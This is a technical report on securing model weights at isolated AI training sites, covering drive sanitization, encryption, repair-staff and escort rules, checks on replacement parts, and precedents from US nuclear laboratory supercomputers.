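When a server changes a file, a solid-state drive writes the new version elsewhere in its flash memory and marks the old one as out of date. It does this because it can write flash one page at a time but erase it only in blocks, which typically contained 64 to 256 pages in 2011 drives. The old version remains until the drive erases the block that holds it.

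In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, tested whether erase commands remove these leftovers. They filled each drive several times with a recognizable pattern, ran the command, took the drive apart and read its flash chips directly. Of 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the standard erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers could not check the result. The other seven behaved as follows:

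- Four erased their data reliably.
- Two worked only if their firmware had recently been reset, but correctly reported when the command failed.
- One reported success although all its data was still there. A computer could even open its file system as usual.

Overwriting was not fully reliable either. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still had about 1 GB of old data, or 1% of the total, after 20 passes. The drives contained 6–25% more flash than advertised, and a server cannot directly address this extra space.

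Every method tested for erasing single files failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the files' contents on the solid-state drives. Training software regularly deletes old checkpoints to make room for new ones, so a drive that appears to contain no weights may still have large parts of deleted checkpoints in its flash.

Modern server drives use different interfaces and newer commands, so four out of seven is not a useful estimate of their reliability. The study's main lesson, that a drive can report success without having erased anything, still applies. Wei and colleagues recommend testing each implementation before trusting it. A large site could do this by taking apart a few drives of every model, but it would have to repeat the test whenever new firmware changed the erase function.

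### Drives that are already broken

A site mostly needs to erase drives because they have failed, and erase commands are least useful on failed drives. If the controller is dead, the drive can't run a command or confirm the result. Staff also can't erase a drive stuck in read-only mode, like those at Meta. Other drives seem to work normally while errors block access to some of their flash.

An attacker may still be able to read the data easily. Wei and colleagues' equipment bypasses the controller, so it would also work on a drive whose controller has failed, if the flash chips are intact and the data is unencrypted. The equipment cost $1,000 to build, a trivial expense for someone trying to steal a frontier model, and the researchers estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and require only moderate technical skill.

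Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge in their draft that destruction may be the only option when a device has failed and other methods of erasing it no longer work. An operator that has not encrypted its drives therefore has to destroy the failed ones or trust the vendor with their contents.

### Encryption from first use

Encryption solves most of this problem if the operator switches it on before a drive stores anything sensitive. The drive then contains only encrypted data, which staff can make unreadable by destroying the key. This is called cryptographic erase, and it takes a fraction of a second on a drive of any size.

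Many drives automatically encrypt everything with a media key stored inside the drive. If such a drive fails, staff may be unable to make it delete the key. To avoid this problem, staff can encrypt the media key with a second key, called a wrapping key, and keep the wrapping key on a separate server inside the site. They can then destroy the wrapping key even if the drive no longer responds, which leaves both the data and the media key on the drive encrypted.

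Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft adds that the operator must know that no sensitive data was on the drive before encryption began, unless someone sanitized the drive first. Staff must also destroy every copy of the relevant keys, including backups. The draft recommends encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard, and requires them for federal agencies.

Validation matters because a drive's encryption can have serious flaws. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel at Radboud University reported such flaws in several self-encrypting drives from Crucial and Samsung. Some models checked the owner's password but did not use it to protect the media key, so an attacker who could modify the firmware could bypass the check. On one model, an old, unprotected copy of the key could remain in the flash after the owner set a password.

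An operator can avoid relying on the drive by having the server encrypt data before writing it. The key is then in the server's memory while the server runs, and an attacker might find it there. Halderman and colleagues used keys recovered from memory to defeat several disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker. In one BitLocker configuration, the computer's TPM released the key automatically at startup, so an attacker could steal a computer that was switched off, start it up and take the key from its memory.

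The same weakness could affect a training server that restarts without anyone entering a password. If a whole tray goes back to the vendor with its drives and its TPM, the vendor may receive both the encrypted data and the means to unlock it. Storing the key on a server that never leaves the site avoids this, as long as the tray keeps no copy of the key.

Staff can also combine methods on a working drive by destroying the key and then erasing the flash. Wei and colleagues describe a design called SAFE that does this and leaves the drive so that a tester can take it apart and confirm that the flash was erased, though not that the key was destroyed.

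Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted data in place, so a thief could keep it and wait for a way to break the cipher. According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, the current US guidelines warn of this for data that stays sensitive for a long time, and mention quantum computers as one possible cause. The risk probably matters less for weights, which lose much of their commercial value as better models appear, than for personal or secret information in the training data.

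### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-88, its guidelines for sanitization, in September 2025. They distinguish three methods:

- Clear protects against simple attempts to recover data through the device's normal interface, for example by overwriting it.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. Cryptographic erase belongs here.
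- Destroy makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the device unable to store data.

The previous edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* gave instructions for each type of device. The new edition (2025) gives them only for cryptographic erase, according to NIST's notice. For other techniques, it refers organizations to IEEE 2883, the NSA's specifications or another standard they have approved.

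IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from an international engineering association, uses almost the same three categories and specifies techniques for different storage interfaces. According to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a commercial summary, the standard no longer accepts shredding as a form of destruction. It also treats the older erase command for ATA drives, the type that Wei and colleagues tested, as unreliable unless the manufacturer confirms that it works.

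Connolly, who works for the erasure software company Blancco, describes similar limits in NIST's final text. NIST advises against shredding or pulverizing all but the least sensitive media, because modern chips store so much data in a small space. It advises destroying highly sensitive media that leave the organization. Blancco sells an alternative to destruction, so it has no obvious reason to overstate NIST's advice to destroy media.

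The NSA's manual is stricter. It requires staff to shred flash devices in a disintegrator from the agency's list of evaluated products or burn them at more than 500 °C, unless that list specifies another method. The manual does not list cryptographic erase as a method, so encrypting a drive does not exempt it from destruction.

| Part | NIST Revision 2, with IEEE 2883 for techniques | NSA manual |
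|---|---|---|
| Flash drive that stays in the organization | Purge where possible | Disintegrate or burn before release from control |
| Flash drive that goes to a vendor | Destroy if the data is highly sensitive; purge may suffice otherwise | Disintegrate or burn |
| Host memory and HBM | NIST sets no waiting time of its own | One hour without power |
| Circuit board with several memory types | Identify each memory and choose a method for it | One hour for volatile memory; disintegrate or burn the flash |

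The NSA's manual does not mention HBM, but its rule for DRAM should apply. The manual also has no entry for GPU boards or motherboards. For hard drives that contain flash, it allows staff to separate the circuit board and sanitize the board as a solid-state device. Its instructions for printers are to remove any permanent memory and treat it separately. A site could handle a GPU board the same way, by removing and destroying the flash chips and then leaving the rest of the board without power for an hour.

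The remaining board would be of limited use for a warranty claim. It probably could not start without its firmware, so NVIDIA would have to agree to accept it and fit new chips before trying to reproduce the fault. The NSA also counts removing activity logs as part of sanitization, and a GPU's error records are some of the evidence the vendor wants. An operator not bound by the manual could copy the flash and compare it with the manufacturer's original firmware. This would reveal unexpected changes, but staff would still have to account for settings and logs that legitimately differ between boards.

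The NSA's treatment reduces a drive to fragments or ash, so it cannot usefully be returned to the vendor. An operator that follows the NSA's rules needs a media retention contract for its drives or has to pay for the replacements. The manual permits release of the remains for disposal or recycling, after a separate decision that they are no longer classified. Memory modules stay intact, because their treatment is an hour without power. The manual's definition of recycling includes preparing a device for reuse, which could cover a return, but the manual doesn't discuss warranty exchanges.

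In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard treat a device exchanged under warranty as outside the organization's control if it will not come back. They treat a device as still under its control if it is repaired on site under the organization's supervision, or repaired elsewhere under a contract that protects the confidentiality of the data. Relying on a contract for outside repairs seems too lenient for an isolated site, because it does not stop a state that has infiltrated the vendor.

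A private AI company can choose how much of this to follow, because the NSA's manual applies to the agency, its staff and its contractors, while NIST's guidelines are for federal agencies and voluntary for private organizations. A site designed to withstand the most capable states has good reason to adopt the NSA's rules for drives, even if every drive is encrypted, because destruction still protects the data if someone has copied a key or the encryption has an unknown flaw. The additional cost is small compared with the value of the weights.

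The site has to destroy drives inside its boundary, because an intact drive is as easy to steal on its way to an outside contractor as on its way to the vendor. Drilling a hole through a drive is not enough, since it may miss some of the chips. The NSA recommends destroying devices in bulk where feasible and mixing the debris, which makes it harder to reassemble any one of them. The site would then have to store failed drives until it had enough for a batch, and guard and count them in the meantime.

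Storage servers may also contain magnetic hard drives, which need different treatment. The usual method is to erase the disk with a strong magnetic field, called degaussing, and then bend the platters. Degaussing does not work on flash. When Wei and colleagues exposed seven flash chips to a degausser, all the data remained intact. The NSA warns that server hard drives made after 2012 may contain flash as well as magnetic disks. Some drives made after 2020 use a laser to heat the disk during writing, and the manual allows only burning for these, at more than 670 °C. These types can look alike, so staff have to check each drive's model number before choosing a method.

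NIST's guidelines also call for a record of each sanitized device, with its serial number, the method and the result. At an isolated site, this record should begin when a drive arrives. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that records made only at destruction show which devices staff destroyed, but not whether others went missing beforehand.

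## Security rules for repair staff and for parts crossing the site boundary

Destroying a failed drive protects the data on it, but a site also has to control who removes the drive, which tools they use and what goes into the empty slot. Most written rules for this come from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Each control has a code, such as MA-5 for maintenance personnel. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, republishes the catalogue and marks which controls it requires in Classes B, C and D, of which D is the strictest.

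The catalogue is for computer systems in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. Applying the controls to a single repair makes the mismatch clear.

### One GPU-tray swap under NIST's controls

Suppose a GPU fails in a liquid-cooled rack with 18 compute trays, and the vendor sends an engineer without a security clearance to replace the whole four-GPU tray. The table shows how the main controls would apply. The text of each control is in FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)*, *Media Protection (MP)*, *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* or *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*.

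| Stage of the swap | Control | What the site does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Remote maintenance (MA-4) | Approves and records any remote session, or refuses it |
| Planning the visit | Controlled maintenance (MA-2) | Approves the job |
| Choosing the people | Maintenance personnel (MA-5) | Keeps a list of authorized technicians and names a qualified escort |
| New tray arrives | Delivery and removal (PE-16) | Authorizes and records its entry |
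| Engineer arrives | Maintenance tools (MA-3) | Inspects the tools and checks USB keys for malicious code |
| Before work starts | Maintenance personnel, enhancement 1 (MA-5(1)) | Clears the memory and removes or disconnects the drives |
| Drives come out | Media storage (MP-4) | Locks them up until staff sanitize or destroy them |
| New tray is in place | Controlled maintenance (MA-2) | Checks that the security functions still work |
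| Old tray waits for repair | Configuration control (SR-11(2)) | Keeps track of the tray and any changes to it |
| Old tray leaves | Media sanitization (MP-6), MA-2 and PE-16 | Sanitizes it, approves its removal and records its exit |
| Old tray stays for good | Component disposal (SR-12) | Disposes of it by a method the site has specified |

The most troublesome step comes before an uncleared person starts work, when MA-5(1) requires the site to sanitize all volatile memory "within the system" and remove or disconnect all permanent storage. If "the system" means one tray, staff can switch it off, wait the hour that the NSA's manual requires, and pull the drives. If it means the whole cluster, every such visit would stop training on 100,000 accelerators.

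The operator therefore has to define the system narrowly or use a clause that allows alternative controls for components it cannot sanitize, remove or disconnect. It would probably need that clause anyway for the flash chips on the tray's boards. It would also need NVIDIA's consent to remove the boot drive.

Under a narrow definition, the other 17 trays in the rack keep running within the engineer's reach, with weights in their memory. The site's own staff could carry the failed tray to a separate repair room, but under standard terms this also needs NVIDIA's agreement. FedRAMP requires the clearing step only in Class D, while an escort is enough in Class C.

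The rules on tools make it easier to use the site's own equipment. Under MA-3, a laptop that holds the site's information may leave only if staff sanitize it or a designated person grants an exemption. If the engineer uses a laptop that never leaves the building, nobody has to sanitize or exempt it after each visit.

MA-4 would let the vendor diagnose the tray remotely, with approval, strong authentication and a record of the session. Class D also requires either that the vendor's computer have security comparable to the site's, or that staff remove the tray from the system and sanitize it before the session, then inspect it for malicious software before reconnecting it. An isolated site cannot connect its training network to a vendor, but it could connect a sanitized tray on a test bench outside the boundary. Inspection can miss malicious software, so it is safest never to return that tray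 to the cluster.

After each repair, staff write a record. According to grokify's *MA*, an online copy of NIST's explanatory text, a useful record includes the date, the work done, the names of the technicians and the escort, and the parts removed or replaced. Adding serial numbers would let the site match each part removed from a server to a part in its storeroom or an entry in its destruction log.

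Several controls in NIST's catalogue would help with repairs but are not in any of the three FedRAMP classes. They include checks at the perimeter for stolen components (PE-3(2)), a named custodian for storage media in transit (MP-5(3)), a second person's approval for sanitization (MP-6(7)) and checks that a delivered part is genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)). An operator that adopts Class D still has to add these itself.

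### Escorts and two-person presence in the SL5 draft

The most specific rules for AI sites come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's catalogue for defence against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026).

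The draft requires all hardware on the isolated network to be inside a Red Zone, a hardened area shielded against radio signals. Only people with SenL-5, the highest of five vetting levels, may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and staff with the second-highest level, and the site must log everything the escorted people do.

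It is unclear whether a visiting engineer can count as one of the two authorized people. The engineer has no authorization to be there alone, so the safer reading is that each visit needs two SenL-5 holders. If the engineer did count, one corrupt escort and one corrupt engineer could together defeat the rule.

The vetting level also creates a staffing problem. SenL-5 is for custodians of model weights. Candidates complete a disclosure form based on the one for US government clearances and are interviewed, and the company screens them again every 13 months. A technician who replaces fans in a Red Zone would need the same clearance or a permanent escort. But clearing more people to SenL-5 gives an attacker more people to recruit. In RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights, some interviewed experts wanted to limit authorized access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. To staff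 repairs without widening that access, the operator could let technicians enter the hall but give them no accounts or keys that unlock the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company may need the government's help to screen people well enough. A site is even more likely to need this help with a vendor's engineer, whose employment history and finances would be harder for it to examine than its own staff's.

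The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones, so an engineer who gets stuck could not show the fault to a colleague by video. It also requires computers that process the most sensitive models to be in shielded racks. Opening such a rack to change a tray weakens its shielding while the other trays may still be running, which leaves only the building's shielding. The site could stop the rest of the rack during the swap, but that would idle 68 more GPUs.

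For the parts themselves, the draft has these rules:

- Accelerators with access to the most sensitive models need protection against tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, including their compute cores and memory. They may erase sensitive data when they detect an attack.
- Chip makers have to guard against tampering during design, manufacturing and integration.
- Staff inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
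- The operator buys from qualified suppliers and manufacturers to keep out counterfeits.
- Before accepting accelerators, the operator tests a sample to confirm that their security features work.

A GPU that automatically erased its keys when someone opened it would be safer to return for repair, but the erasure could also destroy some of the evidence that the vendor needs to find the fault.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

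The SL5 draft has no section on maintenance or media protection, so it lacks rules for diagnostic laptops, repair records and failed drives. It omits these topics because it is a partial overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. For the rest, Thiergart and colleagues rely on existing high-security baselines. They plan to map the standard to Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High and other frameworks.

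Class D appears to be the current equivalent of FedRAMP High. If so, an SL5 site would inherit most of the controls in the table above, but it would get the perimeter checks and the custodian for media in transit only if another framework added them.

Leaving out maintenance is harder to justify for vendor contracts. A purchase agreement can determine for years who may open a server, whether failed parts must go back to the vendor and how the vendor diagnoses faults. An operator has the most bargaining power before it orders 12,500 servers. The draft's purchasing guidance tells buyers to specify shielded racks and security features for accelerators, but it doesn't mention repair rights. Repair rights belong in the first version under the Task Force's own criterion of long preparation time.

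The draft also depends on hardware that may not be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. A repair gives someone physical access, so for now the site can't rely on the accelerator's own security features and has to control the people who touch it.

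### Checking replacement parts

A new part contains none of the site's secrets, but someone may have altered it before delivery. That risk is greater with a refurbished part. FedRAMP's supply chain guidance requires providers to document the custody of replacement devices before they enter the boundary. These records help only if everyone who handled the part filled them in honestly.

#### Attestation

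Attestation lets a device prove its identity and report which firmware it is running. As an accelerator starts, a protected circuit called the root of trust calculates a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Another computer then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. An isolated site would have to import an updated list with each firmware release.

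Attestation would expose a counterfeit GPU that lacks a genuine key, or a genuine GPU with unapproved firmware. It would not detect a tiny component soldered to the GPU's board, because the root of trust measures only firmware. A refurbished GPU would also pass as genuine, no matter who had handled it, because it still has its original chip and key. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass all its other protections, which would include attestation.

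The SL5 draft requires attestation only for accelerators. A replacement tray also contains a baseboard management controller, network cards and drives, each with its own firmware. The draft leaves startup checks on these components to other frameworks and the operator's policies.

#### Signed firmware

An accelerator that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer can reject an altered version, even if the attacker controls the rest of the server. Signatures have the same limits here as for any other firmware update. A spare part that has been on a shelf for a year may also have old firmware with a valid signature and a known flaw, so staff should compare the version with an approved list and update the part before it joins the cluster.

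#### Sample inspection

Inspecting a random sample of parts is likely to catch a bad batch but unlikely to catch a single altered part. If staff inspect a random 10% of delivered parts and always recognize tampering, they have a 10% chance of catching one altered part. With 20 altered parts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sampling would therefore probably catch a counterfeiter who sells parts in bulk but miss a state that altered one network card.

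Real inspections would do worse because staff won't recognize every change. An X-ray can reveal an extra chip if inspectors have an image of an unaltered board for comparison, but it can't show what is in the firmware. Some material analysis damages the part. The acceptance test in the SL5 draft is meant to check that security features such as memory isolation work as specified, so an altered accelerator could pass it.

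#### Quarantine

Staff can also hold new parts in a separate area for a few weeks and run them on a test server there. The delay gives the vendor time to report a compromise in its supply chain, and the test runs would find parts that fail early. NIST's explanation of PE-16, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-16 Delivery and Removal*, mentions isolating delivery areas from the system and from stored media.

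A quarantine requires the site to keep more spare parts. If the site replaced 3–9% of its GPUs a year, the range inferred from Meta's logs, a 30-day quarantine would hold about 250 to 740 GPUs. Malicious firmware that stays inactive until it detects a real training job would pass the test runs. The storeroom also becomes a target, because someone who gets in could alter parts after staff have checked them.

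Of these measures, attestation and version checks are worth applying to every part that supports them, because a computer can do both automatically. The more expensive inspections should focus on network cards and management controllers, because these parts handle data or control the server and may lack the protections that accelerators have.

The site can also limit what an altered part could achieve. A network card that secretly stores data is useful to a thief only if the card can transmit the data or the thief gets the card back. If the site never returns failed cards, someone would have to smuggle the card out, but this policy would not protect against parts altered for sabotage.

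### How RAND, New Zealand and NIST treat the problem

RAND's 2024 report is stricter than the SL5 draft in some respects. Its version of SL5 includes supervised access for everyone, routine rigorous inspection of devices, and hardware only from the operator itself or "an extremely reliable source". Taken literally, the last rule would exclude many ordinary vendors of cards, drives and cables. The report also puts security ahead of keeping the system running, and gives the example of refusing to connect an external device to the isolated network even to debug a critical production fault. This would rule out plugging a visitor's laptop into a failed server that is still on that network.

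RAND's report covers only theft of the weights, not the model's integrity, so its measures are a better guide to parts leaving the site than to incoming spares that might sabotage training. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the measures for SL3, two levels below the top, would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

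In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that operators could build with proven technology. The two views are compatible because the newer design has the narrower purpose of protecting finished models while they answer requests. It uses data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, and strict separation between parts of the system. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make it less suitable for general use.

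Those restrictions would be harder to accept at a large training site, where researchers change the software often and one fault can stop the whole run. Restricted physical access is much easier to maintain at an inference site, because copies of a finished model can work independently and a broken server could stay switched off until a scheduled visit.

New Zealand's rules deal with repair visits more directly. Under *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025), from the country's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, cleared technicians should preferably do repairs on site. An uncleared technician must have a cleared and briefed escort who protects the information and equipment and has the authority to direct the technician. This authority is useful because an escort who can only watch and report might hesitate to stop an experienced engineer halfway through a job.

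New Zealand's manual only recommends its other rules. It says agencies should clear the equipment before an uncleared technician starts, provide enough escorts, choose escorts who understand the work and inspect equipment that returns from repair. It also recommends protecting equipment sent for repair according to the most sensitive information in the area it will return to. A power supply going back to a hall that holds model weights would then need the same protection in the repair shop as a GPU, even though it stores almost no data. This makes sense because the main concern is that someone may have added something to the power supply while it was away.

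NIST's newest document on AI data centers so far offers little guidance on repair staff. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft, covers the computing environment, including threats to baseboard management controllers and the firmware that starts a server. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. The draft recommends physical air gaps in some cases, according to a quotation in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An operator following that advice would have to look elsewhere for rules on the people and parts that cross the gap.

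### Whether an escort can follow the work

An escort protects well against simple theft. The escort can notice if the engineer pockets a drive, touches the wrong tray or plugs in an unfamiliar device. The engineer also knows that the site is recording the visit, which should discourage opportunists.

An escort may watch every step of a repair without understanding any of them. A vendor's engineer who changes trays every week knows the equipment better than most security staff do, and could explain away an unusual step as part of the diagnosis. Loading altered firmware also looks exactly like loading the correct version.

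The rules differ on how much an escort needs to know. In Classes C and D, FedRAMP requires anyone escorting an uncleared technician to be "technically qualified". NIST's explanation of the control, in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel*, ties this competence to the maintenance being done, so general computer skills would not be enough for work on a liquid-cooled GPU tray. GCSB recommends, but does not require, an escort who understands the work. The SL5 draft's own escort rule requires vetting but not technical skill, although a site that follows the draft would probably inherit NIST's requirement from the underlying baseline.

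An escort qualified to judge each step of a tray swap could probably do the swap. A site that requires such escorts would then need the vendor's engineer mainly for unusual faults, which are the jobs its escorts are least likely to understand.

The site should use its own technicians for routine swaps if the vendor will authorize them. When a vendor engineer has to come, the site can pair a security officer with a technician as escorts under the two-person rule. The technician should handle the hardware while the engineer gives instructions, and load any firmware from the site's checked copy. The escorts then have to recognize departures from a written procedure, which is much easier than judging an improvised repair. For a fault without a written procedure, staff can replace the whole tray and keep the old one for later study. This uses more hardware but avoids an open-ended diagnosis in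 the hall.

Even an excellent escort can't see what a chip is doing. Checks after the repair, including attestation, are therefore necessary however closely someone watched.

### What compliance can show

The rules are good evidence of what security specialists consider necessary, but none of these documents reports how often escorts notice a theft or inspectors find an altered part. RAND based its recommendations largely on interviews and a review of known attacks, which is a reasonable way to decide what to defend against but doesn't measure how well the defences work.

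Compliance also does not show how strict a site's rules are. NIST leaves many details for each organization to decide, such as who approves the removal of equipment and which information staff must erase first. FedRAMP does not specify these details for the maintenance controls either. One operator could require two senior officers to approve every outgoing tray while another let the shift technician do it, and both could comply. Anyone assessing a site needs to see the rules it chose, along with its repair records.

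Records can reveal some security failures. If the log lists 40 drives removed from servers but only 39 received at the shredder, one is missing. But a complete log doesn't prove that an engineer loaded the right firmware or that an escort was paying attention.

An operator can get better evidence by testing its own controls. NIST's catalogue includes tests of sanitization equipment and attempts to smuggle out data, and RAND recommends mock attacks on physical security. For repairs, a trusted tester could pose as a vendor's engineer and try to leave with a drive, or slip an altered card into a delivery. Even if staff caught all of 30 such attempts, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a miss.

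## Case reports: isolated supercomputers, sealed data centers and lost equipment

Operators rarely publish tests of this kind, so the next best evidence comes from sites that already repair computers under similar restrictions, and from companies that lost control of their equipment or of the people servicing it. The closest precedent for an isolated AI site is a classified supercomputer at one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia). Commercial vendors build these machines and help repair them.

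### How El Capitan became a classified machine

Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 45,056 AMD accelerators in 11,264 servers for Livermore's El Capitan as of November 2025. The system has less than half of 100,000 accelerators, but it has 90% as many servers as a 100,000-accelerator cluster of DGX H100s, which would have 12,500. Each El Capitan server has only four accelerators that can fail, compared with eight in a DGX H100.

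Livermore let users onto El Capitan before isolating it. According to LeGendre and Bertsch's *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (2025), HPE staff installed the servers in the spring of 2024. Administrators got access in June, and the first users then worked on an unclassified network. The laboratory accepted the system in October and moved it into the classified environment in March 2025.

The vendor therefore had most of a year to find weak parts and loose cables before the machine held any secrets. An AI developer could do the same, so that many of the early replacements happen while parts and engineers can still move freely. Waiting nine months would be expensive because accelerators lose value quickly, but the developer could train less sensitive models in the meantime. It would also have to check the hardware and reload the firmware before closing the site, because an attacker could have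 tampered with either during the open period.

LeGendre and Bertsch do not cover repairs after the move. The documents that the laboratories send to bidders have more detail.

### Who repairs the laboratories' machines

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) describes what the laboratory wanted from the vendor of its next large system. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) includes answers to bidders' questions about smaller clusters for all three laboratories. The signed contracts may differ from both.

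| | Los Alamos National Laboratory, large system | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for the vendor's repair staff | Q clearance | None, only a site badge |
| Parts store on site | Enough for two weeks | Enough for at least one week |
| Spare servers on site | At least 1% of the total | Optional spare cluster |
| Return of failed parts | No rule for parts that can hold data | Allowed if the part holds no data, or after approved clearing |

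Los Alamos requires a Q clearance, the US Department of Energy's highest, for the area where the machine will be, so the vendor has to obtain it for its support staff. People without it may help with the installation if the vendor arranges and pays for third-party escorts. This is questionable, because an escort company paid by the vendor has a reason not to slow the vendor's work. An AI operator would do better to employ the escorts itself.

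NVIDIA's published service options don't include a permanent on-site engineer, but Los Alamos has such a job. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *HPC Technical Consultant, Onsite (LANL) Los Alamos, NM* advertises a post maintaining the company's supercomputers there five days a week, plus on-call work. Applicants must be US citizens and able to obtain a Q clearance. A resident engineer needs vetting only once and learns the site's procedures, but also has years to study its weaknesses, so the site would still need to apply its two-person rule.

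Los Alamos also requested prices for two kinds of support. Under one, the vendor works around the clock and reaches the site within four hours of a request. Under the other, the vendor works nine hours a day, five days a week, and trains the laboratory's own staff to repair hardware the rest of the time, with manuals and written procedures. The second option is a direct precedent for an AI operator that wants NVIDIA to authorize its technicians. The laboratory also wants direct contact between its staff and the engineers of the companies that make the processors and accelerators, which would help with faults that the server maker can't explain.

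Livermore already has its own technicians. A job posting on ClearanceJobs describes a team of 15 who support the computing center 24 hours a day and whose work includes hardware repairs. If each works a 40-hour week, three or four are on duty at any time, on average. An AI site can't use this as a staffing ratio, because the team also looks after power and cooling, and the posting doesn't give the share of repairs that vendors do.

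Livermore set a looser rule for the smaller clusters. It told bidders that repair staff would need only its standard badge for people without a clearance, subject to a security review, and that it expected the same at the other two laboratories. Livermore didn't explain why in its answers to bidders. Some of these clusters may be unclassified, or the laboratories' own staff may bring broken servers out of the secure area. The nuclear laboratories therefore have no single rule on clearances that an AI operator could cite.

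### How the laboratories size their spares

Los Alamos sizes its first parts store using the vendor's estimate of the mean time between failures for each field-replaceable unit. The expected number of failures is the number of parts multiplied by the number of hours the store must cover, divided by the mean time between failures. For example, if drives fail at 1% a year, the mean time between failures is about 876,000 hours. The 125,000 drives in 12,500 servers would have about 48 failures in two weeks (125,000 × 336 ÷ 876,000).

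A store with exactly 48 drives would run out early almost half the time, because the number of failures varies by chance. About 65 drives would reduce that risk to 1%, if drives fail independently. Los Alamos requires the store to support "all normal repair actions" but does not specify a margin of this kind. The requirement does not cover failures from a power fault or a bad batch of parts.

Vendors have a reason to overestimate the time between failures, because a longer estimate means a smaller and cheaper parts store. To counter this, Los Alamos checks the store against actual failures and requires the vendor to enlarge it at the vendor's expense if it is too small. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) also compares each bidder's failure estimates with its proposed parts store when evaluating bids. An AI operator could put both measures into a purchase contract.

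A two-week store of spares would be too small for an isolated site that quarantines new parts. If failures suddenly increased and the site ordered more spares, a 30-day quarantine would keep them out of use for two weeks after the store ran out. The laboratory's minimum of 1% spare servers also looks low. For 12,500 servers, that would be 125 spares, compared with 625 at the 5% Cui and colleagues estimated for Delta. Los Alamos runs many separate jobs, so it can tolerate a few missing servers more easily than a site running a single synchronous training job.

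The spare servers at Los Alamos belong to a separate hardware support cluster, with its own network and storage, where staff can test new parts and diagnose faults without touching the main machine. The vendor must not put a failed part back into the main system to check whether the fault was temporary, but may test it in the support cluster with the laboratory's consent. Google reseats a processor in the same machine, which saves parts, but the Los Alamos rule keeps suspect hardware away from sensitive work.

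Replacement parts may be "remanufactured" if the vendor has fully tested them, which is less cautious than an isolated AI site should be.

Los Alamos also asks for a way to track every hardware failure and replacement over the system's lifetime, and for serial numbers that staff can read without taking a server apart.

### Which failed parts may leave a laboratory

The nuclear laboratories return failed parts, and Livermore told bidders that they prefer to return as many as their security procedures allow. Before returning a part that may keep data without power, they need a statement of volatility from the vendor. Under Livermore's definition, such parts may include not only drives but also motherboards, network cards, storage controllers and baseboard management controllers, because these can store passwords and details of the system's configuration. Livermore says ordinary memory modules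 are "not an issue".

If a part keeps data, the vendor can propose steps for clearing it. The part may go back to the vendor once the laboratory's security staff have reviewed and approved those steps. Each laboratory controls its own security plan, but for these purchases the three work with the vendor on a single statement of volatility that is valid at all of them. AI companies could also share this work, since many of them buy the same servers.

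This is good evidence that a high-security customer can get vendors to document the memory on their boards. It is weaker evidence about returning GPUs. The laboratories had no firm plan for GPUs in these clusters in 2020, so the answers don't cover boards that carry HBM. The answers also don't specify whether parts from classified clusters face stricter rules than parts from unclassified ones.

The laboratories seem to be stricter when they retire a whole machine. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* repeats *Wired*'s account of the retirement of Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor at Livermore. Staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand, had the system boards and processors shredded, and reduced the flash memory to powder. By then, returning parts would not have brought warranty replacements. An isolated site that had paid for the right to keep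 its failed parts would have no need to return them from the first day.

Destroying drives in large numbers is practical. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024), staff removed and shredded more than 32,000 hard drives from one storage system, although the data was unclassified. At a failure rate of 1% a year, the 125,000 drives in an AI cluster's servers would take more than 25 years to reach that many failures, so the volume should not be an obstacle. An AI site would need different equipment, because flash drives must be ground more finely than hard drives.

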